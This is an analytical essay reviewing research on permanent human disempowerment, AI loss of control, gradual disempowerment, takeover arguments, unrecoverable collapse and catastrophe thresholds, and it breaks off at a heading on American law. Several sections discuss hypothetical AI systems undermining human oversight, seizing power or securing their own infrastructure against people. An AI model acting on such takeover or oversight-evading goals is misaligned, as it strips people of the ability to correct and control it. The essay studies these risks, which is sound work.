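An economy of machines could cause extinction through indifference only if people had already lost the power to stop it. People could also lose that power and survive. Permanent disempowerment means that humans lose meaningful influence over the future and have no realistic way to regain it.

As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people can have meaningful influence without supervising every machine or understanding how it works. A city whose water system runs on software that no councillor understands still controls its water if the council can check the results and hire someone to replace the software. Automation (a machine does work that people used to do), delegation (a machine decides on their behalf) and dependence (they would struggle without it) can therefore all be extensive without disempowering anyone. A temporary loss of control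 isn't permanent disempowerment either, because people regain their influence.

People can have little influence now and good prospects of regaining it, or the reverse. Sienicki and Sienicki score present influence between 0 and 1 and treat the chance of avoiding permanent loss as a separate probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people under a failing junta score 0.2 but have a 90% chance of recovering their influence. People in a democracy score 0.8 but have only a 30% chance of keeping their influence in the long run, because machines are taking over the country's army, courts and tax base. The democracy is then in more danger of permanent disempowerment, even though its people have more influence now.

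"Disempowerment" also has a milder sense. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines "situational disempowerment" in real conversations with chatbots and distinguishes it from deference, which need not be a problem. The paper treats a whole society's loss of influence as a more permanent and structural condition.

### Losing control of AI

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, define loss of control to include cases where recovery is "extremely costly" as well as cases where it is "impossible". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research pointed out that this wording left it unclear whether a very difficult recovery counted. The 2026 definition includes such cases, so loss of control covers disasters from which people recover with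 great difficulty.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) classifies cases by whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". It predicts that the impossible cases would range from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity, and would last indefinitely. Only the impossible cases could amount to permanent disempowerment, and some of them would not. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) noted that an irreversible loss of control of some AI systems is not necessarily catastrophic. For example, people might never manage to delete a program that copies itself from server to server, but still run the world as before.

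Disempowerment could also happen gradually, if people rely so heavily on AI for important decisions that their own control fades. The chapter by Bengio and colleagues mostly leaves aside this passive loss of control and covers the active kind, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts both as loss of control. A probability for "loss of control" may therefore leave out the gradual route to disempowerment.

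Experts disagree widely even about the active kind. According to Bengio and colleagues, some consider the severe scenarios implausible because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. They disagree because they have different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, whether the systems will tend to use those abilities to undermine human control, and whether people will deploy them where they could do serious damage. Bengio and colleagues conclude only that the likelihood is uncertain and the potential severity is extreme.

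Stix and colleagues tried to make the idea more precise by reviewing how researchers describe loss of control. They found 40 relevant scenarios in 130 works, but only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They then distinguished three degrees of loss of control by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

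| Degree | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain, with damage below about $1.4 billion |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering, difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but possible |
| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent events, such as human extinction |

This scheme leaves out permanent disempowerment. Stix and colleagues put it out of scope because of its uncertain nature, and it would have been hard to place with their method anyway. They use the same economic damage figure to measure both severity and persistence. A world in which humans were rich but permanently powerless might show no economic damage, so it would rank at the bottom of both scales, alongside trivial incidents. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that economic damage may not be a perfect measure, but it hardly measures loss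 of influence at all.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A group in control can set and change its goals, has a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and has enough capacity to deal with obstacles. Its parts' goals also fit well enough with those of the whole.

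This definition doesn't require control over AI, so Chin and colleagues argue that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. Suppose thousands of automated trading and logistics systems interacted so fast that no government could keep food prices stable. No AI would be ruling anyone, or trying to, but people would have lost the ability to reach a goal they care about. Conversely, people might have no direct control over a particular AI and still get what they want.

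The definition is very broad, and Chin and colleagues accept that losses of control in their sense have long been possible. They add that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so a company that loses control of its stockroom may still control its strategy. Permanent disempowerment would be an irreversible loss of control at the highest level, over the direction of civilisation.

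### How people could lose influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence without an AI seizing power or a sudden jump in AI capabilities. In their account, institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. Employers need workers, who then have money to spend. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even ideas need living people to spread them, so a belief that destroyed its followers would tend to die out. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than elections, and that it is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen a society without it. Their nearest example is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income instead of taxes and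 tends to be less responsive to its citizens.

Institutions' dependence on people doesn't fully explain how they treat them. Norway has enormous oil revenues and remains a democracy, and many countries support pensioners whose labour they no longer use. Slaveholders depended on slaves but treated them brutally. A defender of the argument can reply that pensioners vote and have working relatives, and that Norway was a democracy long before it found oil. Kulveit and colleagues accept that institutions have done abhorrent things to people they relied on, but argue that there was a limit, because a system that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed. This is a good reply about bare survival but a weaker one about freedom, and Norway suggests that strong institutions can outlast the conditions that helped to create them.

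AI could remove the dependence. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved to others, but AI may come to do nearly all cognitive work better and more cheaply. Firms and states that insisted on human decisions would then fall behind those that did not. Expecting this shift could speed it up, since people have little reason to train for jobs they expect machines to take. *Who's in Charge?* describes an intermediate stage in which people working with AI outcompete people working alone. If the output of these teams reflected human values less faithfully, important work could increasingly diverge from what people want before any AI competed with them on its own.

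Economists disagree about whether human labour will lose its value. Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment, although other studies found fewer jobs for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. All of these studies looked at AI that still needed a lot of human help, so they are weak evidence about the effects of AI that can work without much help.

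*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique posted on an online forum, accepts that human wages might vanish but argues that people would still own the machines. All income would go to human owners of capital if AI systems earned nothing, and governments could heavily tax any wages the systems did earn. It concludes that a small number of people would end up with economic power, which is worrying, but that humanity as a whole would not lose it.

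Kulveit and colleagues answer the point about ownership with the example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This example shows that owners can lose power, but because the aristocrats lost it to other people, it doesn't show that humans as a whole can. Ownership also needs a state to enforce it, and by then machines might be running the courts and the police. A rising income doesn't guarantee influence either. If the economy grew a hundredfold while the human share of it fell from 100% to 2%, people would be twice as rich but have almost no influence over economic decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and contrast it with absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs.

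Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of human influence over the economy, the state and culture would reinforce one another, so people might not be able to use the state to regain economic influence. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the proceeds on lobbying and advertising. A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them, and automated surveillance could help it stop protests before they begin. AI companions and AI-written media could shift what people believe and want. Even remedies can backfire. If a government used taxes on AI profits to support everyone, people would have an income, but the government would gain leverage over them.

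Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes things worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so it is unrealistic to expect a society to slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a slow process gives people time to understand the problem, possibly with the help of AI. The reply is that the same process also weakens the means of resistance. A general strike, for example, works only while employers need workers. Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues underrate backlash, but backlash would be most effective early on, when the danger is hardest to see.

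Even if all of this is right, some people might keep their influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose theirs if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. It guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite reliably aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

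It also sketches its best case for the other side. In a world of about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs, people might gain an advantage by using AI that devotes some of its resources to worthless aims of its own, and adopt ideologies that excuse this. The human share of resources would then keep shrinking. That is possible, but Kulveit and colleagues don't show in comparable detail how the last powerful people would lose power. They make a better case that most people could lose their influence than that everyone could.

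### Many harms at once, or a sudden takeover

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes a broader route. Bales assumes a world that at first resembles today's: no single actor dominates, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI has limitless ambitions. In this model, AI causes several harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and concentrated wealth, which interact and do far more damage together than they would separately. The combined damage causes or amounts to an existential catastrophe.

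The harms interact mainly by weakening society's ability to respond. Inequality breeds unrest, repeated emergencies exhaust governments, rich people who can shield themselves have little reason to act, and disinformation makes it hard to agree on what is wrong.

Bales sees three ways for this to end in existential catastrophe. Power could become extremely concentrated in a few people, companies or countries. Institutions could hand over so many decisions that interacting AI systems, rather than humans, steer society. Or AI systems could deliberately take over. The handover of decisions is close to what Kulveit and colleagues describe, but Bales puts more weight on the goals the AI systems would pursue. Many would serve the narrow interests of one group. Others would pursue something measurable instead of what people want, for instance by raising national income through industries that make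 everyone ill.

Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to deserve study, and the model doesn't show that any of it is likely. Bales deliberately focuses on harmful interactions but acknowledges that harms can offset one another. For example, a dramatic AI accident might lead to regulation that prevents other damage.

The better-known route is a sudden takeover. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung argues that disempowering humanity would be useful for a wide range of misaligned goals, so an AI with such goals would try to do it. Dung concludes that if such an AI is capable of succeeding by 2100, humanity will be disempowered by then.

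In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales examines the claim that powerful AI would leave humans powerless. One party can gain power without another losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich while other people become healthier. An AI whose task is to recommend a stock within the next minute would gain little from ruling the world, though one with long-term goals that require vast resources might benefit from it. Even an AI that wanted human labour might get it more cheaply and safely by paying for it than by using force. The takeover argument therefore needs strong assumptions about the goals and abilities of AI systems. The argument for gradual disempowerment can avoid these, but it depends on strong assumptions about how hard people will compete and how badly they will coordinate.

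One route can also make another more likely. An AI that already ran much of the army and the economy would need less skill to seize the rest, and a divided and distracted society would be less likely to stop it. Bales therefore thinks a takeover is more plausible during a polycrisis than in today's world. A forecaster who estimated the chance of takeover by imagining an attack on today's institutions would miss this effect.

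### Points of no return

People may lose the ability to recover long before they have lost most of their influence. *Disempowerment spirals*, an essay on how complex systems fail, describes a loop in which a threat weakens the capacity to respond to it, as HIV destroys the immune system that should fight it. For a society, that capacity includes reasoning (noticing the problem and working out what to do), implementation (doing it) and coordination (getting people to act together). People can no longer recover once their remaining power falls below the growing amount needed to contain the threat.

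Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity starts with 100 units of power and loses five each year, while the power needed to reverse the loss starts at 20 units and rises by five each year. After eight years, both equal 60. People would still have more than half of their original power, and daily life might look normal, but from then on they could no longer reverse the loss by themselves. If, like Ord, we date a catastrophe to its point of no return, this one happens in year eight.

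Nobody could expect to identify that year while living through it. *Disempowerment spirals* concludes that analysts should pay less attention to how such a process ends and more to catching problems early, while they are still easy to contain.

### Four hard cases

Some cases clearly do or don't meet the definition, but others depend on whose influence counts. In the table, we assume that each situation would otherwise last forever.

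| Case | If any human's influence is enough | If most people need influence |
|---|---|---|
| Prosperous humans with no say | Disempowerment | Disempowerment |
| A human dictator who rules through AI | Not disempowerment | Disempowerment |
| A delegation people could revoke but never do | Not disempowerment, if revoking it would work | Not disempowerment, if most people could take part in revoking it |
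| People who already have little power | Not disempowerment while someone else has influence | Disempowerment only if they have no realistic way to gain influence |

The simplest case is a world where humans are prosperous but have no say in what happens, because permanent disempowerment doesn't depend on how comfortable people are. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in such a world to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

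The dictatorship is harder to classify. In the article on takeover, Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment: domination, in which somebody has illegitimate power over you; incapacitation, in which you lose the ability to build a good life; and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the shape of civilisation. A dictator with an AI army would dominate everyone else and might incapacitate them, but would not disenfranchise humanity, because a human would still make the decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki do not specify how influence has to be distributed.

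It makes sense to count a human dictatorship as permanent disempowerment, since only one person in eight billion would still have influence, and to state separately whether a human or an AI is in charge. The two cases call for different precautions. Better alignment would help prevent rule by an AI, but it might make a dictator's AI more obedient.

Delegating decisions to AI isn't disempowerment if people could revoke the delegation, even if they never do. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could increase people's effective control, because such AI would be less selfish and more competent than they are. But people can keep the formal right to revoke a delegation after they have lost the ability to do so. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after a few months of using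 it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct mistaken AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. These are small effects on individual tasks, and they don't show that whole societies would lose the ability to govern themselves. They do suggest that people may lose the ability to take decisions back if they never use it, so the best evidence that they still have it is that they sometimes use it.

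Many people, including most subjects of autocracies, have almost no influence over civilisation today. Chin and colleagues mention a related objection, that humanity can't lose control because it never had any. But even people with very little power can lose the chance of gaining more. Their rulers still need workers and soldiers, dictators die, and revolutions sometimes succeed. Permanent disempowerment would end those chances, so for these people the important condition is that there is no way back. They might also fear a change of ruler less, since, as Bales notes, a cruel dictator's loss of control is different from a democracy's.

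### Is it as bad as extinction?

How bad permanent disempowerment would be depends largely on how the new rulers, human or machine, would treat people and what they would do with the future. Bales leaves open that some forms might be desirable. Sienicki and Sienicki count a loss of agency as existential only if it is extensive enough to curtail humanity's potential. Whether it does is partly a judgement about values.

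Greaves's test compares the value an event destroys with the value immediate extinction would destroy, so its result depends heavily on how good life under AI would be and on the threshold chosen. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a future under human direction is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. Rule by AI has an even chance of giving people a future worth 60 or one worth nothing, so its expected value is 30. The expected loss is 70% of the loss from extinction, which would make AI rule an existential catastrophe at a threshold of 50% but not at 90%. If AI governed much better than people would have, there would be no loss under the test, although anyone who values self-government for its own sake would disagree.

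Even if disempowered people lived comfortably at first, they would depend on their rulers to keep providing for them. Bales observes that humanity currently has a safeguard against extinction because people who care whether it survives make many of the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues warn that without influence, people might eventually be unable to obtain enough land, energy or food. A 1% chance each century that the rulers let humanity die out would compound to about 63% over ten thousand years. A self-governing humanity would also face dangers, but it could work to reduce them.

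## Permanent loss of societal infrastructure: collapse without recovery

Disempowered people might still have running water, full shops and reliable electricity. After an irreversible collapse, the survivors can never get these back.

Scholars often define collapse in political terms. Roman's *Theories and Models* cites the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of a society's established complexity. That definition fits the fall of an empire, but a state can end while most of its infrastructure keeps working. For example, the Soviet Union's power stations continued to run after it broke up in 1991.

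It makes more sense to assess this outcome by which functions people have lost. Sienicki and Sienicki set no numerical threshold for collapse. They ask assessors to name the functions that matter, measure the loss and say how much restoration would count as recovery. Recovery does not have to recreate today's institutions or machines.

Most of what a civilisation needs falls under power, food, water, communication, manufacture, knowledge and government. In a second research draft, on whether collapse could lead to permanent technological stagnation, Rodriguez draws on Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge* to describe simple ways of meeting many of these needs.

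| Function | Today's systems | What survivors might use |
|---|---|---|
| Power | National grids | Water wheels, windmills, generators made from car parts |
| Food | Farm machinery, synthetic fertiliser, world trade | Ploughs, manure, crop rotation |
| Water | Pumps and treatment plants | Boiling, or filters of sand, gravel and charcoal |
| Communication | Phone networks and the internet | Printing presses, improvised radios |
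| Manufacture | Global supply chains | Small workshops using charcoal and scrap metal |
| Knowledge | Universities and digital records | Surviving libraries, teaching by word of mouth |
| Government | States and international bodies | Inherited laws and customs |

A society living on these substitutes would be much poorer than ours, but it might still be able to rebuild. After an outage, the people who ran the old systems repair them. After a long but recoverable collapse, their descendants have to relearn how, which Rodriguez expects to be much harder because everyone who saw the old systems working will have died. In an irreversible collapse, some lasting obstacle prevents every later generation from rebuilding.

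### How AI could bring the systems down

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two ways that several services can fail together. In a common-mode failure, the services fail under the same conditions because they share a weakness. If hospitals, banks and grid operators all relied on one AI model, a single flaw might disable all of them. In a cascade, one failure causes the next. Phone networks need electricity, deliveries need phone networks, and cities need food deliveries. A cascade can also reinforce itself, as when broken communications slow the engineers trying to repair them.

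Backups don't help if they depend on the same networks as the systems they are meant to replace. But a failure in one service doesn't always spread to the services connected to it, because independent operators, alternative suppliers and emergency procedures can each stop it.

Attackers could also use AI to bring systems down. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) lists four possible causes of a worldwide loss of electricity: nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, solar storms, coordinated cyberattacks, and a pandemic so deadly that essential workers stay at home. AI could plausibly contribute to the last two. Known cyberattacks on power systems had been fairly limited when the paper appeared, and how long a blackout lasted would depend heavily on whether an attack damaged equipment or only disrupted software. Manufacturers need 12 to 24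 months to make a large power transformer, often to a custom design, and their factories need electricity.

AI could also make recovery harder without breaking anything. If it ran a water or power network for decades, the engineers who understood the network would retire, and they might not be replaced. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep the legal authority and the physical means to switch a system off but have no workable alternative to it. A fault that engineers could once have fixed in a week might then last for years.

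### A collapse built from smaller failures

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how several of these problems could combine. In her "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She contrasts this with the "decisive" hypothesis, in which existential catastrophe comes from a sudden, overwhelming event, typically caused by a superintelligence.

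Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices are part of almost every activity. She calls it "the perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

By the time the crisis begins, fabricated images and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hijack household devices to attack power and communication networks, while small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments watch their citizens so closely that many people no longer speak freely. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Rival blocs have split the world economy, and automated trading makes markets unstable.

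Then the collapse begins:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents and leaves billions of people in the dark.
2. Essential services stop, and the weakened financial markets crash.
3. Protests and riots spread, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order.
4. Faults in AI systems that had seemed minor get worse, disrupting health care and communications.
5. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate a worldwide response.
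6. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, possibly fought with AI weapons.

The cyberattack starts the collapse, and the earlier damage prevents people from containing it. A society with trusted institutions and a stable economy might suffer the same attack and recover. The scenario doesn't require an AI that is superintelligent or has the goal of making humanity fail.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without causing human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. She replies that today's world is far more connected, so a failure in one region can quickly affect all the others, as happened with COVID-19. This is a good reason to expect a modern collapse to spread further than earlier ones. It also suggests recovery would be harder, because there might be no undamaged neighbour to help. But it doesn't explain why survivors could never rebuild. The thought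 experiment makes a global catastrophe easier to imagine than a permanent one, and she gives no probability for either.

She also answers the objection that so many interacting harms are impossible to track. She argues that this complexity is a reason to monitor how harms combine and to look for early warning signs. She accepts that such monitoring still needs a lot of development and that researchers should test the hypothesis with simulations.

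### Food without electricity or industry

Moersdorf and colleagues studied what would happen to farming if electricity failed worldwide and most industry stopped. They fitted a statistical model to global yields of corn, rice, soybeans and wheat, which together supply 57% of the calories and 61% of the protein that people eat. They then used it to predict yields without modern inputs.

The model assumes that in the first year farmers have no electric irrigation pumps and only about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticides. Stored diesel keeps farm machinery running for about a year. After that, farmers have no fuel, synthetic fertiliser or pesticides, and depend on draft cattle and their manure. The model also assumes that some transport continues, so that supplies reach farms and food reaches people.

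| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

The losses are largest where farming is most industrialised. Parts of Central Europe could lose up to 75% of their production, while yields in Africa fall by about 26% on average.

Moersdorf and colleagues think the real losses would probably be larger than their model predicts, because they lacked suitable worldwide data to account for seeds or farmers' knowledge of older methods. Most corn, for instance, grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy from specialised companies, and those companies would probably stop producing it. An earlier estimate based on pre-industrial yields put the overall fall at 60%. The Moersdorf model implausibly predicts that rice yields would rise without pesticides, so its figures for individual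 crops are approximate.

A fall of this size could cause an unprecedented famine. The world's food reserves typically last only four to seven months, and many people live far from the places that grow their food. But a harvest half the size of today's could still feed billions of people, especially if they ate the corn and soybeans that now go to livestock. The study doesn't estimate deaths or model recovery. It supports the view that losing infrastructure would be a global catastrophe, but gives little reason to think the loss would be permanent.

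*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines the reverse case, in which farming fails and industry survives. It assesses whether the United States could start producing food without outdoor crops before its stocks ran out. The scenario assumes no direct deaths or damage to infrastructure, which the study acknowledges is a simplification. The country's large food reserves would give it time to adapt, and its varied industries might mostly keep running without foreign trade.

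In both studies, either industry or farming remains at least partly usable. Industry might be able to make up for lost farms, and farms can produce some food without industry. A disaster that ruined both would be far worse than either study suggests.

### What earlier societies lost and rebuilt

Farming arose independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago. Rodriguez takes this as evidence that survivors who had lost farming would redevelop it fairly quickly if the climate was suitable.

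Industrialisation is harder to judge because it has started only once, in Britain. Some historians think other societies came close. Northern Song China (960–1127) had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machinery, but growth stalled as the Song dynasty fell in the thirteenth century. The Roman Empire had expanding trade and rising coal production. If these societies failed to industrialise through bad luck, survivors of a collapse might industrialise again fairly easily. But if Britain industrialised because of a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention, recovery could take a very long time. Rodriguez finds no consensus among scholars.

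People can also lose a skill even when examples of its products survive. Builders mostly lost the ability to make concrete after Roman times and recovered it only in 1824, although they could have studied the Pantheon throughout. A loss can therefore last more than a thousand years and still be recoverable. On one of the Torres Islands in Vanuatu, people lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes for generations and became trapped.

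### Could industry start a second time?

The main physical argument against recovery is that industrial society has already used the resources that were easiest to extract. *What future for the Anthropocene?* (2015) explains that miners take the richest deposits first. For fuels, the important measure is the ratio of energy obtained to energy used in extraction. A ratio of 20 to 1 leaves 95% of the energy for other uses, while a ratio of 2 to 1 leaves only half. Only a small fraction of the carbon fuel in the Earth's crust yields more energy than its extraction uses, and an even smaller fraction offers the high returns that industrial civilisation was built on.

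Rodriguez agrees that survivors would find fewer accessible resources but doubts that this would prevent recovery. In 2018 a single American surface mine, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons of coal, twice Britain's output in 1850. Survivors could reach some of the mine's coal without advanced technology, although they would need modern machines to match its output. They could also use charcoal, wind and water power. Metals would be easier to get than fuels because ruined cities would be full of scrap. Easily mined sulphur is scarcer than it was, but survivors could extract sulphur from pyrite, a common mineral.

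Rodriguez's case for recovery is convincing for one collapse but weaker for several. She thinks there may be enough resources to rebuild once or even a few times, but is much less sure that a civilisation could keep rebuilding after repeated collapses. Each new industrial society would burn more of the best remaining fuel.

Written knowledge seems easier to preserve than practical skills. Of the world's 2.6 million libraries, about 80,000 are in countries that have very dry regions and would be unlikely to take part in a nuclear war. Books there could last for centuries. But people learn many practical skills from one another. In a small population with few teachers, most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher and few surpass them, so skills can decay over generations. A growing population can reverse this decline.

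A changed climate might be the most lasting obstacle. Rodriguez published her 2019–2020 draft more than two years after writing it. She warned that parts were probably wrong and said she now thought stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming might make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers. After such warming, temperatures would not return to current levels for hundreds of thousands of years, and humanity might stagnate for millennia.

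### How long might recovery take?

Rodriguez starts with a guess that, if history ran again, industry would take about 10,000 years to appear after farming. She then estimates how much the remains of the old civilisation would speed this up:

- natural resources and leftover equipment: 0.5 to 1.5 times as fast
- surviving knowledge: 1.1 to 2 times
- faster population growth: 1.1 to 3 times
- inherited institutions and values: 5 to 10 times
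- a possible aversion to technology: 0.9 to 1 times

Multiplied together, these factors make recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast, so it would take between 100 and 3,700 years. If the first industrial revolution was a lucky accident that would normally take 90,000 years, the range becomes 1,000 to 33,000 years.

Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, and Rodriguez calls her view of their effect very speculative. Without that factor, the first range becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years and the pessimistic range 10,000 to 165,000, so recovery could be slower than the original development.

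Rodriguez also puts the chance of eventual recovery at 97% to 99.99%. This assumes that natural disasters have at most a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity each year, a limit based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. If we use only the record of *Homo sapiens*, the limit rises to one in 14,000. For the recovery times above, her lowest estimate then falls to 32%, though compounding the annual risk over 33,000 years gives only about 9%.

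In both cases, the calculation estimates whether humanity would survive long enough to recover. It assumes that survivors would recover given enough time, so it can't be evidence that no permanent obstacle exists.

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates repeated collapses in ten imagined futures, each lasting 1,000 years. In its model, a civilisation uses up a stock of resources at a steady rate. It collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes, stays inactive for a time, then restarts with part of its original stock.

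In one future, the civilisation begins with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it lasts 240 years. It is then inactive for a century and restarts with 60 units, which last 24 years. As this pattern repeats, the civilisation is active for about 38% of the millennium. If it restarted with 120 units each time, it would be active for about 48%.

Blanco and colleagues found that the rate of resource use and the share of resources recovered after a collapse usually mattered most across the ten futures. They chose the collapse and recovery settings to fit each story and did not measure them in real societies. The model also restores some resources after every collapse, so it can't show whether a collapse would be permanent.

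### Three hard cases

A ten-year worldwide blackout would far outlast the world's food reserves and stored farm fuel, and the resulting famine could kill a large share of humanity. But the catastrophe would be recoverable once power returned, because many engineers, farmers and doctors would still be alive, as would people who remembered the society they were trying to rebuild.

A collapse that leaves only farming societies for a thousand years is harder to classify. It was recoverable if their descendants then build new industries, even after some forty generations, but irreversible from the start if a ruined climate or a lack of fuel rules out industry forever. Both classifications assume that a civilisation needs industry. Rome and Song China were civilisations by any ordinary standard, and someone who required only cities, writing and government might say that a world like theirs had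 lost nothing essential. Anyone assessing such a collapse therefore has to state what level of recovery would be enough.

A civilisation that works only while AI systems maintain it still has its infrastructure, even if its people understand little of it, because all seven functions still work. If the AI stopped, people would face an outage or a long collapse if they could relearn the necessary skills in time, but one failure might cause permanent loss if they never could. Independent backup systems, people who keep their expertise, and regular practice at switching over would reduce that danger. Whether the population is also disempowered depends separately on whether it can change what the AI does.

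### Why permanence is hard to achieve

Societal collapse seems the hardest of the three outcomes to make permanent. Extinction is permanent by definition, and rulers who disempower humanity may have a reason and the means to keep it disempowered. Survivors of a collapse would want to rebuild to get food, light and medicine, and there might not be anyone trying to stop them. For the collapse to be permanent, something would have to prevent every group in every region from recovering for as long as humanity survived.

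Rodriguez applies similar reasoning to the idea that survivors might reject the technology that caused the collapse. Every group would have to keep rejecting it for millennia, even though any group that changed its mind would gain an advantage. Forcing everyone to comply would probably require advanced technology.

The evidence for this optimism is limited. 80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience* warns that very little research exists on survival after a collapse and that its own conclusions could be wrong. A permanently hostile climate, or repeated collapses that use up the remaining fuel, would hinder recovery more than losing any particular machine or skill.

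Another objection is that a hostile AI would destroy its own means of survival by wrecking the world's infrastructure, because computers need electricity, cooling, spare parts and somebody or something to do repairs. This is a strong objection to scenarios in which a capable AI deliberately causes a general collapse. It does not apply to accidents, human attackers or the accumulation of failures that Kasirzadeh describes, because none of these requires an AI that plans for its own future.

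A hostile AI might also secure its own power stations and robots before destroying everyone else's. But if it then stopped people from rebuilding, they would be permanently disempowered as well, and the AI's continued rule would explain why they couldn't recover. If the AI failed along with the grid, it could no longer interfere with the survivors, so the collapse would be permanent only if the AI had left behind a lasting obstacle to recovery, such as a severely altered climate.

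## Where harm becomes catastrophe: the thresholds in use

Under California law, a risk from AI is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident. In one forecasting tournament, a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths. Both figures are severity thresholds, the amounts of harm at which an outcome counts as catastrophic under a law, survey or company policy. The second is about 16 million times the first, and neither depends on whether the survivors recover.

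Two kinds of threshold are used to separate a catastrophe from a lesser harm. The first is the size of the harm, measured in deaths, injuries or money. The second is whether the harm is permanent, which separates an existential catastrophe from a global one. Most official definitions consider only size, so they can easily include a disaster that the world recovers from in ten years but may exclude a permanent loss that causes no deaths.

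The choice of threshold for catastrophe can change a probability more than any disagreement about the facts. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, estimate that an asteroid or comet about 30 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, hits Earth roughly once a century, and one about 3 kilometres across, large enough for global devastation, roughly once in 10 million years. An astronomer asked for the chance of a "catastrophic impact" could give either answer, and the two differ by a factor of 100,000.

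### Scholars and forecasters

Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković gave the best-known figures in their introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). They counted an event that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of economic damage as a global catastrophe, but not one that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage. They did not specify where the threshold falls within that thousandfold range.

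Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths and severe disruption to the world's social and political order as examples of catastrophic harm. Under the second example, an event can be catastrophic even if nobody dies. Chin treats existential risks as the subset of catastrophic risks that threaten humanity's long-term potential, so the size of the harm defines the whole class and permanence distinguishes its worst members.

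The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) to estimate the chance of several disasters. It defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a world population below 5,000. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold for catastrophe at 800 million deaths.

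Forecasters' questions could be settled by counting survivors under a cut-off of this kind, but it isn't the strict definition of extinction. Humanity would count as extinct if 4,000 people remained, although some estimates of the minimum viable population are much lower. If 8,000 people survived a disaster in such poor conditions that their descendants died out a century later, the tournament would not have counted an extinction at the time of the disaster, although the loss was already irreversible.

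### American law

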